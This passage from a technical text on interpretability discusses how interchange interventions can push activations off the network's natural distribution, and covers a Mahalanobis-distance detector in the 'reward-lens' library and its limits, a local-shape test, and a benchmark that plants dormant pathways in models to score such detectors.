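| DAS loss only | 0.032 ± 0.003 | 0.997 ± 0.001 |
| Modified CL loss only | 0.007 ± 0.001 | 0.9988 ± 0.0005 |

The distance fell by more than three quarters, but the IIA had little room to improve. A harder test used maps trained on a group of closely spaced classes and tested on a group of widely spaced ones, and vice versa. In this test, the CL loss gave a higher IIA than the DAS loss. Across 30 training runs, the distance on the training classes explained 73% of the variation in IIA on the other group. The runs also used different losses, which could have affected both the distance and the IIA, so this result does not show that the distance caused the errors.

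Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a swap may still activate unused pathways even when the distance is small. The loss reduces both harmless and harmful departures, and a small harmful one may remain. The target can also be unnatural when it is an average. In the three-unit network, the average of the two A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which sets all the units to 0 and produces the answer "B".

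A swap can mislead without creating an unusual activation. Sutter and colleagues note that with parasite features, which connect two unrelated directions, the swapped state may be one the network reaches on other inputs. Measuring the distance to all natural activations would miss this. Comparing the swapped state with activations from inputs that have the intended values could detect it, but such inputs do not always exist.

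Automatic checks have similar limits. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, measures how far a patched activation a lies from the mean μ of natural activations, relative to their covariance Σ:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ))

By default, the library flags activations with D greater than 2. It classifies a flagged patch as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in the output, and as harmless otherwise. The threshold for D has to depend on the number of dimensions, because a typical point from a 768-dimensional normal distribution has a D of about 28. The size of the effect is also an unreliable guide to harm. A correct swap can have a large effect while departing from the network's usual activations only in directions that don't affect later layers, and a dormant change may have no effect in the contexts tested.

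Grant and colleagues propose a more direct test. They estimate the local shape of the natural activations from those nearest to the swapped activation, and treat the part of the swapped activation that does not fit this shape as its departure. They then add this departure to many natural activations and check whether the output changes. The test can still miss dormant changes that affect the output only in contexts outside the test set.

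Measuring how well such detectors work requires cases where the right answer is known. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) creates these cases by giving real models extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark's ordinary prompts. The harmful interventions are therefore known, and the detectors can be scored on how well they identify them.
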